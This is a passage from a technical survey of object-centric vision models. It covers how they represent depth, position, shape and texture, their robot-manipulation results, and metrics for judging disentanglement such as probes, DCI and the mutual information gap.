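Henderson and Lampert tested the model on simulated rooms with one to four static objects and on traffic from a driving simulator. With objects made of voxels (small cubes), the average error in depth was 5.8% of the true distance for rooms and 20.1% for traffic. In traffic, the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 66% of pixels, and the model placed distant parts of the street too close. With objects made of triangle meshes, the error was 6.7% for rooms but 126% for traffic. These figures are averages over four training runs, not counting runs that diverged early.

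The depth scores cover every pixel, including many that belong to walls, roads and buildings. A more direct test of object position is whether the model's three-dimensional boxes match the true ones. The voxel version had an average precision of 0.33 for rooms and 0.035 for traffic, where 1 is perfect. This measure is harsh because it also penalises wrong sizes and cars split in two. Still, the results show that a fairly accurate depth map does not guarantee accurate object positions.

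Moving objects bring back some of the ambiguity. A car that keeps pace with the camera hardly shifts in the image, just like a mountain on the horizon. Henderson and Lampert acknowledge that video leaves the three-dimensional structure ambiguous, and they add several penalties to training, including one on the objects' speeds.

Their training is unsupervised in the sense that it uses no masks, boxes or depth labels, but it does need a measured camera path. That path is often available for a robot, but the requirement rules out most internet video.

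#### Without the camera's path

*SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021) is trained on colour video alone, without being given the camera's path. It gives each object one code for the whole clip and each frame one code for everything that affects the whole view, such as the camera and the lighting. To predict a pixel, the decoder combines an object's code with the frame's code, the pixel's coordinates and the time. An object's code cannot change from frame to frame, so the effects of an unpredictable camera have to go into the frame codes.

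They tested this split by swapping codes between videos. Combining object codes from one video with frame codes from another produced the first video's scene, viewed along the second video's camera path. On CATER, a set of rendered videos with a moving camera, they also trained small networks to predict each object's position in the room. A perfect score is 1, as with the probes on DINO features.

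| Input to the predictor | Score for object position |
|---|---|
| The object's code | 0.71 |
| The object's code and the time | 0.87 |
| The object's code, the time and the frame's code | 0.88 |
| The codes of the other objects | −0.06 |

The frame code adds almost nothing, so the object's code must hold its position in the room rather than relative to the camera. The separation is less complete in the other direction. Together, the object codes predicted the camera's location with a score of 0.04 and its orientation with a score of 0.29. Kabra and colleagues conclude that object codes cannot predict the camera's pose, but the location score supports this better than the orientation score does.

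*SIMONe* is the least supervised model here and the hardest to interpret. No entry in its code is reserved for distance, so a user who wants to recover distance has to train a predictor on labels of true position. CATER's camera also starts every clip from the same place, which gives the model a fixed reference point that ordinary video lacks.

Another limit is that editing an object's position can produce a plausible room without putting the object where the user asked. In simulated playrooms, Kabra and colleagues found entries that mainly controlled an object's position or size. But when they changed the position of a set of shelves, the shelves slid along the wall, because shelves in the training data always stand against one.

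### Several views of the same scene

Photographs taken from different places provide the same evidence as a moving camera. *Unsupervised Discovery of Object Radiance Fields* (Yu, Guibas and Wu, 2022) uses four views of each training scene. Its model, uORF, turns one view into slots, and each slot controls a radiance field, a function that gives a colour and a density for any point in space. To render a pixel, the model follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it. Dense material near the camera blocks whatever is behind it, so the objects' positions determine their order. Training compares the rendered views with the real ones.

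After training, uORF needs only a single image, so the ambiguity between size and distance returns. The model has to resolve it using what it has learned about typical objects and rooms. This should be easier in synthetic scenes than in real ones. In one of the datasets, for example, all the chairs in a scene have the same shape.

Yu and colleagues tested how well the model divided scenes into objects in views it had not received. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the true grouping, it scored 83.8 for simple solids, 74.3 for rooms with identical chairs and 56.9 for rooms with varied chairs and floors.

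The uORF paper also measured an edit against the correct answer, which few of these papers do. In each of 500 test rooms, it moved one chair to a random place and compared the model's pictures with true renderings of the new arrangement, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixel error is lower. uORF scored 29.3, compared with 23.2 for a radiance field with one code for the whole scene and 23.1 for Slot Attention. On the same kind of room, uORF scored 29.6 for new views without any edit, so moving a chair barely lowered its score. However, the score covers the whole picture, and the edit leaves most of it unchanged.

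An object's distance in uORF depends on where its field is dense, and no single number in the slot records it. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes a successor that takes location out of the slot, projects each object's two-dimensional location into space, and decodes the object in its own coordinates. The paper's own method replaces radiance fields with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft blobs, each with explicit coordinates. The stated reason is that a radiance field's implicit form limits what other programs can do with it.

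uORF uses no masks or depth labels, so it counts as unsupervised by the usual definition. But someone has to photograph each training scene from several places, and the model needs to know where the cameras were. Yu and colleagues note that a similar model from 2021 also required true depth for every view. That model had labels for the very quantity it was supposed to work out.

### Measured depth as a training target

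Sensors can provide distance directly. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to output depth from colour video. The model extends SAVi, a slot model that learned by predicting how each pixel moves between frames. Motion is a poor guide to parked cars and to any scene where the camera is moving. But depth usually changes as sharply at the edge of a parked car as at the edge of a moving one.

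The model decodes each slot into a depth map and a mask, then uses the masks to combine the maps into one prediction. The target at each pixel is log(1 + d), where d is the distance to the camera. This target rises by 0.61 between 5 m and 10 m but by only 0.09 between 50 m and 55 m, so training gives more weight to nearby things. Elsayed and colleagues found in early experiments that this scaling was crucial for reliable training.

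For real driving video, the model's depth targets came from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance at scattered points. The loss skips every pixel without a measurement. From these sparse targets, the model learned to segment and track objects in the Waymo Open dataset, which contains 798 training scenes of 20 seconds each.

Elsayed and colleagues call this unsupervised in the sense that nobody tells the model which pixels belong together, and on their project page they call LiDAR depth a "self-supervision target". This is reasonable for the grouping of pixels, but the training for depth is supervised because the sensor provides the right answer, even though no person wrote the labels. In the tests on synthetic video, the slots also started from the true bounding boxes in the first frame, which told the model how many objects to follow and where they were.

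*SAVi++* decodes a depth map but has no depth variable in its slots. A user can read an object's distance from the map, but can't move the object farther away by editing a depth entry in its slot.

### Particles with three coordinates

Zhang and colleagues' model, which takes measured depth as an input, does have such an entry. With depth known, the only unknown in the pinhole equation is the object's size. If the focal length is 500 pixels, an object that spans 100 pixels at 5 m must be 100 × 5/500 = 1 m tall. The main version of *3D-DLP* combines the depth images from two fixed cameras into a cloud of coloured points, then sorts the points into a 64 × 64 × 64 grid of voxels, each with the average colour of the points inside it. Every particle has three numbers for position and three for size, along with its transparency and appearance.

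This version has no composition order. If the disc is 20 voxels from the front of the grid and the square is 40, the decoder places them in different voxels, even if one would cover the other in a photograph. Where two particles overlap in the same voxel, the decoder mixes their colours in proportion to their opacity. Positions are relative to a fixed box around the workspace, so anyone who knows the box's size and the camera's location can calculate a particle's distance from the camera in metres.

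Another version takes a colour image with a depth channel and keeps the order variable, because it still assembles a flat picture. Each particle has two position coordinates, a composition order and a separate code that decodes into a small patch of distances, so the model represents order and distance separately. Distance is harder to read here than in the voxel version, because a user has to decode the patch first.

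Zhang and colleagues say that separate codes for colour and depth make depth more accurate, since colour otherwise dominates training. Their comparison does not clearly support this, because a single combined code did better on two of three measures of image quality, and none of the three isolates the error in depth.

#### Edits and ablations

When Zhang and colleagues changed a particle's position, the object moved, and when they changed its size, the object grew or shrank. They show this only in pictures, which show that the variables work roughly as named, but not how precisely. The true coordinates are known in simulated scenes, so one could measure how closely a particle's position matches its object's, or how far the object moves when the particle's coordinate changes by a tenth.

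The ablations measure reconstruction. The table gives results for a simulated block-stacking task. PSNR here covers only occupied voxels, and IoU compares predicted with true occupancy.

| Version | PSNR | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 20.2 | 0.81 |
| Without the extra colour loss | 19.4 | 0.79 |
| Keypoints from learned heatmaps | 15.1 | 0.57 |
| Keypoints from the raw voxels | 13.5 | 0.51 |
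| Crops half as wide | 11.8 | 0.50 |
| Crops a quarter as wide | 11.2 | 0.53 |

Heatmaps, which locate keypoints in two-dimensional particle models, work badly on a mostly empty grid. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with K-means clustering, which groups occupied voxels by colour and location, and they start a particle at the centre of each group. They also use a colour loss, because squared error alone lets the model match brightness with shades of grey. This loss visibly changes their pictures but has only a small effect on the scores.

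Crop size matters most. The default crop is 16 voxels wide, a quarter of the grid's width, and halving it harms reconstruction more than changing the keypoints does. But a crop that wide can easily include parts of neighbouring objects, so the size that helps reconstruction may also make the particles less separate.

In another test, a model with 24 particles reconstructed robot scenes better than models with 8, 16 or 40. Only about 15 of the 24 were active on average, which suggests that the model can leave spare particles unused.

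*3D-DLP* learns to divide measured points among objects without training on masks or boxes, but its distances come from depth sensors and calibrated cameras. Labels also helped indirectly in its real-world test. The dataset contains only 14 scanned scenes, so Zhang and colleagues used its segmentation labels to rearrange the objects on the tables and create more scenes.

#### Robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues then used the particles to control simulated robot arms. They adapted the controller from *EC-Diffuser*, which learns from demonstrations, and trained it on either three-dimensional particles or two-dimensional ones from one or two cameras. They used 12 tasks from the MimicGen benchmark, with 200 demonstrations each, and 10 from RLBench, with 100 demonstrations and a written instruction each. The last column of the table gives results for two controllers that use the whole voxel grid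 without dividing it into objects, EquiDiff on MimicGen and PerAct on RLBench. All figures are percentages of successful attempts.

| Task | 3D particles | 2D, one camera | 2D, two cameras | Whole voxel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MimicGen, mean of 12 | 48.1 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 47.3 |
| Stack Three | 70.0 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
| Mug Cleanup | 64.0 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| Kitchen | 86.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
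| Coffee | 36.0 | 72.7 | 82.0 | 70.7 |
| Coffee Preparation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| RLBench, mean of 10 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Push Buttons | 57.3 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 92.8 |
| Close Jar | 16.0 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 55.2 |

On MimicGen, three-dimensional particles score 14 points higher on average than two-dimensional particles from the same two cameras. About half of that gain comes from the Kitchen task, where both two-dimensional versions failed every time. EquiDiff scores almost as high on average as the three-dimensional particles, so much of the gain may come from having depth, whether or not the code divides the scene into objects. But EquiDiff is a different controller, and it does much worse than the particles at stacking three blocks and much better on both coffee tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the particles' failure on Coffee Preparation to the code not cleanly isolating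 the cup.

On RLBench, the three-dimensional particles did better than both two-dimensional versions on nine of the ten tasks. Zhang and colleagues report the four largest margins as 19 to 48 points, but those figures match the margins over PerAct. Against the better two-dimensional version, seven of the nine wins are by less than 7 points, and with 25 attempts per evaluation, a single attempt changes the score by 4 points. The clear gains are on turning a tap (17 points) and pushing buttons (29 points). The loss on Close Jar is probably due to the coarse grid, since a small lid covers few voxels and the two-dimensional particles come from sharper images.

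The two-dimensional particles in these tests came from colour images without depth. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a controller trained on the version of *3D-DLP* that takes a depth channel but keeps two-dimensional positions. Such results would show how much of the advantage comes from the depth input and how much from giving each object a third coordinate.

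## Dividing appearance into shape, colour and texture

Once a code has separate variables for position and depth, an object's appearance vector holds everything else about how it looks. The red disc in the opening example had the appearance vector (1.1, −0.4, 0.7), and none of these numbers has a known meaning. Neither translation nor an additive decoder determines the axes within this vector. Researchers have tried to separate attributes by giving shape and texture different inputs, by dividing each slot into blocks tied to learned prototypes, and by treating a slot as a sum of vectors, one for each attribute.

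### Giving shape and texture different inputs

Majellaro and colleagues took the first route with DISA, a model that extends Invariant Slot Attention. Invariant Slot Attention already computes a position and scale for each slot, and DISA reserves further entries for shape and for texture. Texture here means whatever fills the outline, including colour and material.

The shape encoder receives the output of a Sobel filter instead of the original picture. The filter measures how sharply brightness changes at each point. If a row of pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0.7 and 0. Only the edge gives a nonzero value, so a plain disc becomes a ring. Slot attention on this outline picture gives each object's shape vector, position and scale. A second encoder processes the full-colour picture, and the model takes an average of its features, weighted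 by the attention weights from the outline picture, to get each object's texture vector.

DISA also has two decoders. One draws each object's mask from the shape vector, without access to the texture vector. The other fills in the colours from both vectors, because the texture has to fit the outline. If this decoder didn't receive the shape vector, the texture vector would have to encode the shape as well.

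Penalising the variance of each entry across slots discourages any remaining mixing of shape and texture. Suppose a texture entry encodes red as 1.0 on cubes and 1.2 on spheres. The difference of 0.2 carries information about shape, and removing it lowers the penalty without making the picture worse. Red and blue keep different values because merging them would raise the reconstruction error.

Majellaro and colleagues tested for leakage by training small networks to predict each property from the vector that should contain it and from the one that should not. On Tetrominoes and Multi-dSprites, two datasets of flat coloured shapes, predictions from the wrong vector were about as bad as guessing. On CLEVR6, colour stayed in the texture vector, but some information about shape leaked into the texture vector and some about material leaked into the shape vector. Material may leak into the shape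 vector because metal objects have sharp highlights, which the Sobel filter keeps. There was also leakage on CLEVRTex, where surfaces are patterned.

Exchanging texture vectors between objects in CLEVR6 swapped their colours and materials but left their outlines unchanged, a cleaner separation than one would expect from these probes. The decoder may ignore the leaked information, or the leakage may vary between training runs, as Majellaro and colleagues suggest. DISA also keeps colour and material together in one vector, so a user can transfer both at once but has no separate colour entry to edit when turning a red metal cube into a blue metal one.

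### Blocks and prototypes

*Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) introduces SysBinder, which further divides each slot into blocks without deciding in advance what each block will mean. The model first computes a weighted average of image features for each slot, as in ordinary slot attention. It then cuts this average into equal segments and uses each segment to update one block of the slot through a separate small recurrent network.

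Next comes a bottleneck. Every block has a memory of learned prototype vectors c₁, …, c_K, and the model replaces the block's value s with a weighted average of them:

s ← Σ wₖcₖ, with w = softmax(s·cₖ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in the block. With two prototypes, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.9, 0.1). The result always lies between the prototypes, so the step discards anything they cannot express. The model repeats the whole cycle several times.

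The memory matters for separating attributes. When Singh and colleagues removed it, the model still found the objects, and probes could still recover their attributes, but the scores for disentanglement (whether each block carries one attribute) and completeness (whether each attribute sits in one block) fell considerably. Two separate blocks need fewer prototypes than a shared one (11 rather than 24 for eight colours and three shapes), but a shortage of prototypes cannot fully explain the separation, because the scores improved as the memory grew.

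Since the blocks have no names, Singh and colleagues had to work out after training what each one represented. They clustered each block's values over many pictures and looked at the objects in each cluster. On CLEVR-Easy, which has plain solids in eight colours, one block grouped objects by shape, another by colour and another by position. On CLEVR-Tex, which uses 57 surface materials, one cluster contained spheres with very different surfaces. Swapping the matching blocks of two objects exchanged the property those blocks represented and left the others unchanged.

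SysBinder's disentanglement and completeness scores were nearly double those of earlier models on CLEVR-Easy and on CLEVR-Hard, which has 137 colours and varies size and material. These gains depended on a transformer decoder that uses all the blocks of all the slots at once. Both scores dropped sharply with a decoder that draws each slot separately. The guarantees for additive decoders therefore do not apply to the higher-scoring transformer version.

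#### From blocks to labels

*Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst et al., 2024) makes SysBinder's blocks easier to read by turning each into a discrete label. It clusters each block's values and gives any new value the label of the closest stored example. This shrinks an object's code from 2,048 numbers to at most 16 labels, such as C4 or H5. A person can look at examples of a label, swap it into another object to see the effect, merge it with a label that means the same thing, or delete it.

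The labels keep most of the information in the continuous blocks. With 2,000 annotated examples from CLEVR, a classifier identified object properties with 97.3% accuracy from the labels and 98.9% from the blocks. With only 20 examples, accuracy was higher from the labels (88.6%) than from the blocks (79.1%).

Stammer and colleagues also used the labels to solve Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects stand for digits. This is a strict test because one misread object can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, a solver completed about half the puzzles using these labels, about 61% using an encoder trained on property labels, and none using SysBinder's own discrete codes. Corrections from simulated human feedback raised the success rate, but corrections from GPT-4 lowered it when there were many example pictures, because GPT-4 merged or removed too many labels.

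The labels do not correspond one-to-one with attributes, though. In one test, a classifier's explanation for the class "large, grey cube" consisted of five labels. Three meant grey, one meant red or grey, one meant large, and none meant cube. An explanation for blue spheres included a label that covered both small objects and some blue ones. Removing colour from such a code would require finding every block that contained it.

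### Adding and subtracting attributes

SysBinder's blocks are equal segments of a slot, which assumes that attributes divide it evenly. Gandhi and colleagues drop this assumption in LinSlot, a model from October 2026. They suppose that a slot is the sum of one vector per attribute, and that each vector may use all of the slot's entries.

Take slots with three entries and these invented vectors:

- red (2, 0, 1), blue (0, 1, 1)
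- cube (1, 3, 0), sphere (0, 1, 2)

A red cube is then (3, 3, 1) and a blue cube is (1, 4, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 1, 0), the direction from red to blue. Adding this direction to a red sphere, (2, 1, 3), gives (0, 2, 3), which is blue plus sphere, so the colour can be edited even though no single entry encodes it.

The arithmetic fails when two attributes interact. Suppose one entry of a slot records how bright an object looks. The entry is 0.8 for red rubber and 0.3 for blue rubber. Metal halves the effect of the paint and adds 0.3 of reflected light, so the entry is 0.7 for red metal and 0.45 for blue metal. Changing rubber from red to blue lowers the entry by 0.5, but subtracting 0.5 from the value for red metal gives 0.2 instead of 0.45. The colour change depends on the material, so the same change can't be added to both.

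For continuous attributes, the mixed second derivative must be zero, which is the same test as for additive decoders. In LinSlot this condition applies to the slot, and the decoder can combine attributes in more complicated ways. If the slot stored the paint colour and the material as separate terms, and the decoder computed the reflection, the edit would succeed on metal too.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a reason to expect an image's code to be a sum of one vector per concept. They consider linear classifiers that learn from some combinations of two-valued concepts and must then classify all combinations, giving the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from. They prove that this is possible only if the codes are such sums and changing one concept moves the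 code at right angles to changing another. In the example, the change from cube to sphere, (−1, −2, 2), is at right angles to the colour change, (−2, 1, 0), so recolouring an object leaves its score along the shape direction unchanged. They found that the codes of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO are only partly additive. Those codes describe whole images, so the result does not directly establish anything about slots.

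#### How additive slots are

Gandhi and colleagues tested slots directly, using pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute of one object. They measured the same change, such as red to blue, on two different objects and computed the cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if the slots were perfectly additive. The ranges in the table cover different slot models.

| Dataset | Same change | Changes of different attributes |
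|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 0.66–0.75 | 0.16–0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard | 0.60–0.65 | 0.15–0.19 |
| CLEVR-Tex | 0.56–0.64 | 0.15–0.17 |
| MOVi-C | 0.22 | 0.10 |

These slot models were not trained to be additive, so the gap between the columns is good evidence of some shared structure. That structure is still far from exact, since two directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.66 differ by a vector about 80% as long as either one. Some of that difference may be noise from the encoder. On MOVi-C, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low value to slots that split or merge objects.

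Edits worked better than expected from the cosine similarities. Gandhi and colleagues took a direction from one pair of objects, added it to a third object's slot and decoded the result. The intended property changed in their pictures, with decoders ranging from a simple convolutional network to a diffusion model. Finding a "red to blue" direction requires a pair of pictures that differ only in colour, so the person making the edit has to supply some of the knowledge that training did not use.

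Position shows the limits of describing a slot with straight directions. An object on a flat floor has two coordinates, but in the 64-number slots for CLEVR-Easy, changes in position spread over an effective 5.6 dimensions. Unless this is mostly noise, position follows a curved surface in the slot, so moving an object right from the left edge changes the slot in a different direction than the same move from the middle.

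#### LinSlot's model and training

The generative model starts with the attributes of each object. For attribute j, it draws a concept, such as red, and then a value cⱼ from a normal distribution around that concept, such as a particular shade. It transforms these values and adds them to get the slot:

s = f₁(c₁) + … + f_M(c_M) + b + noise.

A decoder then turns all the slots into a picture. To go the other way, the encoder first finds the slots by slot attention and then divides each one by block attention:

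1. Project the slot onto learned directions uₖ, which gives the pieces vₖ = (s·uₖ)uₖ.
2. Start each block from a random value.
3. Let the blocks compete for the pieces, so that the blocks' shares of each piece sum to one.
4. Rescale each block's shares to sum to one over the pieces, and use them to average the pieces after a learned linear map.
5. Update each block from its average, using its own small networks.
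6. Replace each block with a weighted average of its 64 prototypes, as in SysBinder, and repeat from step 3, for three rounds in all.

This is slot attention one level down, with blocks in place of slots and pieces of a slot in place of image patches. The training loss is

L = reconstruction error + λ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where ŝᵢ is the slot rebuilt by adding up its transformed blocks. The evidence lower bound for this model has another term, which keeps blocks close to their concepts. Gandhi and colleagues leave it out because the prototypes do the same job, though their proof of this relies on simplifications, such as giving every concept the same spread.

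Training has two phases. The first trains only the slots and the decoder. The second freezes the decoder and adds the blocks. The decoder then receives half its slots directly from slot attention and half rebuilt from blocks.

#### What the theorem covers

Gandhi and colleagues prove that the blocks are identifiable up to reordering and shifts (the proof also allows rescaling) under these conditions:

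- The slots are fixed in advance.
- Each fⱼ is piecewise affine.
- All the blocks together have no more dimensions than the slot.
- No attribute's number of concepts equals the product of two other attributes' numbers.

An earlier theorem on mixtures of normal distributions already limits the possible changes to reordering, rescaling and shifting single dimensions. The proof then counts clusters to show that one attribute's dimensions cannot be scattered over several blocks. If size has two concepts and shape has three, a block that mixed them would have six clusters, so it could not be mistaken for a colour block with eight. The last condition rules out the case where there are also six colours and the counts match. The counting also assumes that part of a block has as many clusters as the whole. If a colour block has one dimension for hue and one for brightness, light red and dark red may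 coincide on hue, and the count would be too low.

The trained models do not meet the third condition because they have 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers each, 1,536 or 3,072 in total, for a slot of 192 numbers. The theorem therefore does not explain their results, although Gandhi and colleagues take the small variation between runs as a sign that their analysis is effective. The model also draws attributes independently, whereas concepts that are meaningful to people can be correlated. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of apples and redness, and uses some labels to guide the division.

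#### Scores and ablations

On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot scored higher than SysBinder and two undivided slot models on disentanglement, completeness and the grouping of pixels into objects. On CLEVR-Tex, it roughly matched the best of them. On CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex, probes recovered attributes less accurately from LinSlot than from the best model. In swaps on CLEVR-Hard, even the best run of SysBinder had trouble with size.

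A variant without the additive penalty, whose decoder receives the blocks directly, also beat the other models on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard and closed the gap in probe accuracy. Much of LinSlot's advantage may therefore come from block attention, regardless of whether slots are sums.

| Version | Disentanglement | Completeness | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LinSlot | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
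| One training phase | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| One phase, no rebuilt slots | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| No networks in step 5 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The training schedule matters far more than the networks that update the blocks, and LinSlot works without those networks. Training collapsed when it had two phases but no rebuilt slots. Even in the full model, completeness is well below disentanglement, so most blocks carry one attribute but some attributes are spread across several blocks, as with the three labels for grey.

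### Where shape ends and position begins

A square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond. A code can represent the diamond as the same shape at a new angle or as a new shape, and either description can reproduce the picture. DISA has no variable for angle, so turning an object changes its shape vector. An angle variable would be ambiguous for symmetric shapes, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn and a disc looks the same after any turn.

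*Learning Global Object-Centric Representations via Disentangled Slot Attention* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) groups orientation with position and size as properties that vary from scene to scene. Shape and surface together form the object's identity. For each object, the paper's model, GOLD, selects an identity from a short learned list, which has ten entries for datasets with ten types of object. GOLD identified objects across scenes with 77% accuracy on an extended CLEVR, 80% on SHOP and 85% on GSO. The best of the other models on each dataset reached 71%, 71% and 66% respectively.

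GOLD did best on GSO, although GSO has the most complex textures of the three datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the bottles and boxes in GSO look similar from most sides, whereas the horses and teapots in their CLEVR scenes do not. In a single picture, a horse seen from the front and one seen from the side have different outlines, and the model has to learn that the difference comes from pose.

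Size also depends on how it is defined. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoCo-SAVi* that giving one object another's appearance vector in Invariant Slot Attention can move or resize it, even when its position and scale entries stay the same. They train their model on such swaps and penalise changes in the object's centre and in the spread of its pixels around that centre. They treat shape as part of appearance, so the object also takes on the other's shape. If a disc becomes a bar five times as long as it is wide and the spread stays the same, its area falls to 37% of the disc's. If size were defined as area instead, the bar would have to be bigger.

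Designers can also use training to choose which factors the model separates. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, mix the latents of two pictures and train the model so that the mixture decodes to a realistic image. A latent comes to represent an attribute of the whole scene, such as style, if it can be exchanged only for its counterpart in the other picture, and an object if it can be exchanged for any of the other picture's latents.

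Shape is even harder to separate from position in objects with moving parts. The two halves of a car have to move together, like those of the disc, so Brady and colleagues treat the car as one object. A robot's forearm is less clear-cut because it can swing while the upper arm stays still, but only around the elbow. As with the chair and its legs, the forearm can be grouped with the rest of the arm or treated separately. Bending the elbow changes the arm's shape if one slot covers the whole arm, but changes the forearm's position and angle if the forearm has its own slot.

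## Testing that each variable does what its name says

On CLEVR6, probes detected leakage between DISA's shape and texture vectors, yet swapping the texture vectors gave clean edits. These results can both be right because a probe tests what information the encoder put into a variable, while an edit tests how the decoder uses it. Calling a variable "position" implies that it passes both tests.

### Reading a variable

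The weakest test, the reading test, trains a probe to predict a factor from the variable named after it, such as the disc's true horizontal position from x. The leakage test trains the same kind of probe on the variables that should not contain the factor. In a clean code, a probe trained on the appearance vector predicts the disc's position no better than guessing. A code that copied the position into every variable would pass the reading test perfectly but fail the leakage test.

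Many papers report only the reading test. In *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran it on SlotAug, a slot model that learns to carry out commands such as moving or recolouring an object. Small networks, called probes, predicted an object's colour from its slot with a score of 78 out of 100, compared with 64 for a similar model trained without commands. The scores for shape and material were 14 and 12 points higher, although no command changed either property. Because the probes received whole slots, these results do not show whether colour and position occupy different parts of a slot.

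A probe's score also depends on the size of the probe and of the code. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) train probes of increasing capacity and plot error against capacity. They call a code explicit if the simplest probe does about as well as the best one. The table shows their results for ordinary autoencoders on MPI3D-Real, a dataset with seven known factors. Informativeness measures how well the best probe predicts the factors. The best score in both columns is 1.

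| Numbers in the code | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A probe can read the factors almost perfectly from an ordinary code of 500 numbers, even though nothing in the code's design separates them. A longer appearance vector also gives a leakage probe more numbers to use, so comparisons between models are fairest when their appearance vectors have the same length.

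#### A leakage test that the encoder can fool

Some designers use a leakage test as a training signal, which makes it unreliable as a test. Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, trained a model to separate pose from appearance. Despite the word "unsupervised" in the title, the training needs pairs of pictures known to share an appearance. As part of the training, a classifier judged whether a pose code and an appearance code belonged together. If the classifier could tell, the codes shared information, so the pose encoder learned to make it fail.

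The encoder fooled the classifier used in training without removing the information. A separate classifier, whose gradients never reached the encoder, could still tell which codes belonged together. Esser and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty on the pose code. The penalty grows whenever the separate classifier does better than the one used in training.

They then tested both versions on Market-1501, a set of pedestrian photographs, using a person-recognition network to check whether generated pictures kept the right appearance. The version without the extra penalty scored 34.8 when it reconstructed a person and 6.6 when it drew that person in someone else's pose. The full version scored 30.2 and 25.4. The version without the penalty therefore reconstructed people better, and its leak showed up only when the pose was swapped.

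#### Why a readable variable may have no effect

The scale variable in ISA predicts object size but barely controls it. Huang and colleagues fitted a straight line from this variable to the radius of the objects that the model draws, and the line accounts for 66% of the variance. A probe would therefore find plenty of information about size. But when they changed the variable, the drawn objects hardly changed size.

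The most likely reason is that the appearance vector also records size. For a large object, the encoder produces both a large scale and an appearance vector that encodes "large", and the decoder can get the size from the appearance vector alone. The two match in every normal picture, so a probe cannot show which one the decoder uses, and the only way to find out is to edit them so that they differ.

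A leakage probe can also give a false positive when apparent size and position are correlated, as they are in perspective views. A better test set varies the two independently.

### Scores that combine many probes

With ten latents and five factors there are 50 pairs to check, so researchers often combine the results into a single score. The best-known set of scores is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a predictor for each factor on all the latents and record how much each latent contributes. This gives a table with one row per latent and one column per factor. Dividing a row by its total gives shares P₁, …, P_K over the K factors, and the latent's disentanglement score is

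D = 1 − H, with H = −Σ Pₖ log_K Pₖ.

H is the entropy of the row. A row spread evenly over the factors scores 0, and a row with a single nonzero entry scores 1. The scale is strict. For a latent with importances 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 over three factors, H is 0.162 + 0.210 + 0.210 = 0.58, so D is only 0.42.

The overall score averages the row scores, weighting each row by its total importance, so unused latents hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns and is high when each factor is captured by a single latent. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

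The diagonal code for the disc shows how these scores can differ. Its latents u and v each contribute equally to predicting x and y, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. But a linear probe recovers x and y perfectly, because they are sums and differences of u and v.

The choice of predictor also affects the scores. Eastwood and Williams tested several models on rendered pictures of a teapot. With lasso, a linear regression that drives unneeded weights to zero, InfoGAN scored 0.75 on disentanglement and β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, which can fit curved relationships, they scored 0.91 and 0.90, so InfoGAN's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.01. DCI scores are therefore not comparable between papers that use different predictors.

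Completeness can also penalise a sensible code. The teapot's horizontal angle wraps around at 360 degrees, so a code that avoids a jump there needs at least two numbers, such as a sine and a cosine. Eastwood and Williams found several latents that resembled these functions.

#### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no trained predictor. For each factor v, they compute its mutual information I(z; v) with every latent, which is the amount that knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. They then take the difference between the two highest values and divide it by the factor's entropy H(v):

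gap = [ I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v) ] / H(v).

To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), we find the two latents that carry the most information about each factor, divide the difference between them by the factor's entropy, and average the results over factors. If objects have eight equally common colours, the entropy of colour is 3 bits. If one latent holds 2.4 bits about colour and the next holds 0.6, the gap for colour is (2.4 − 0.6)/3 = 0.6. If both held 2.4 bits, the gap would be 0, so MIG penalises codes that duplicate a factor across latents as well as rotated codes.

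A badly mixed code can still have a high gap. *FAVAE*, a paper from 2019, points out that the gap can be large when a single latent collects all the factors, because no other latent then carries much information about them. DCI would detect this, since that latent's row would be spread over every factor.

The gap also compares single latents, so it can miss a leak spread across many of them. Each of 60 appearance latents might hold very little information about position while all 60 together determine it. A leakage probe trained on the whole vector would detect this.

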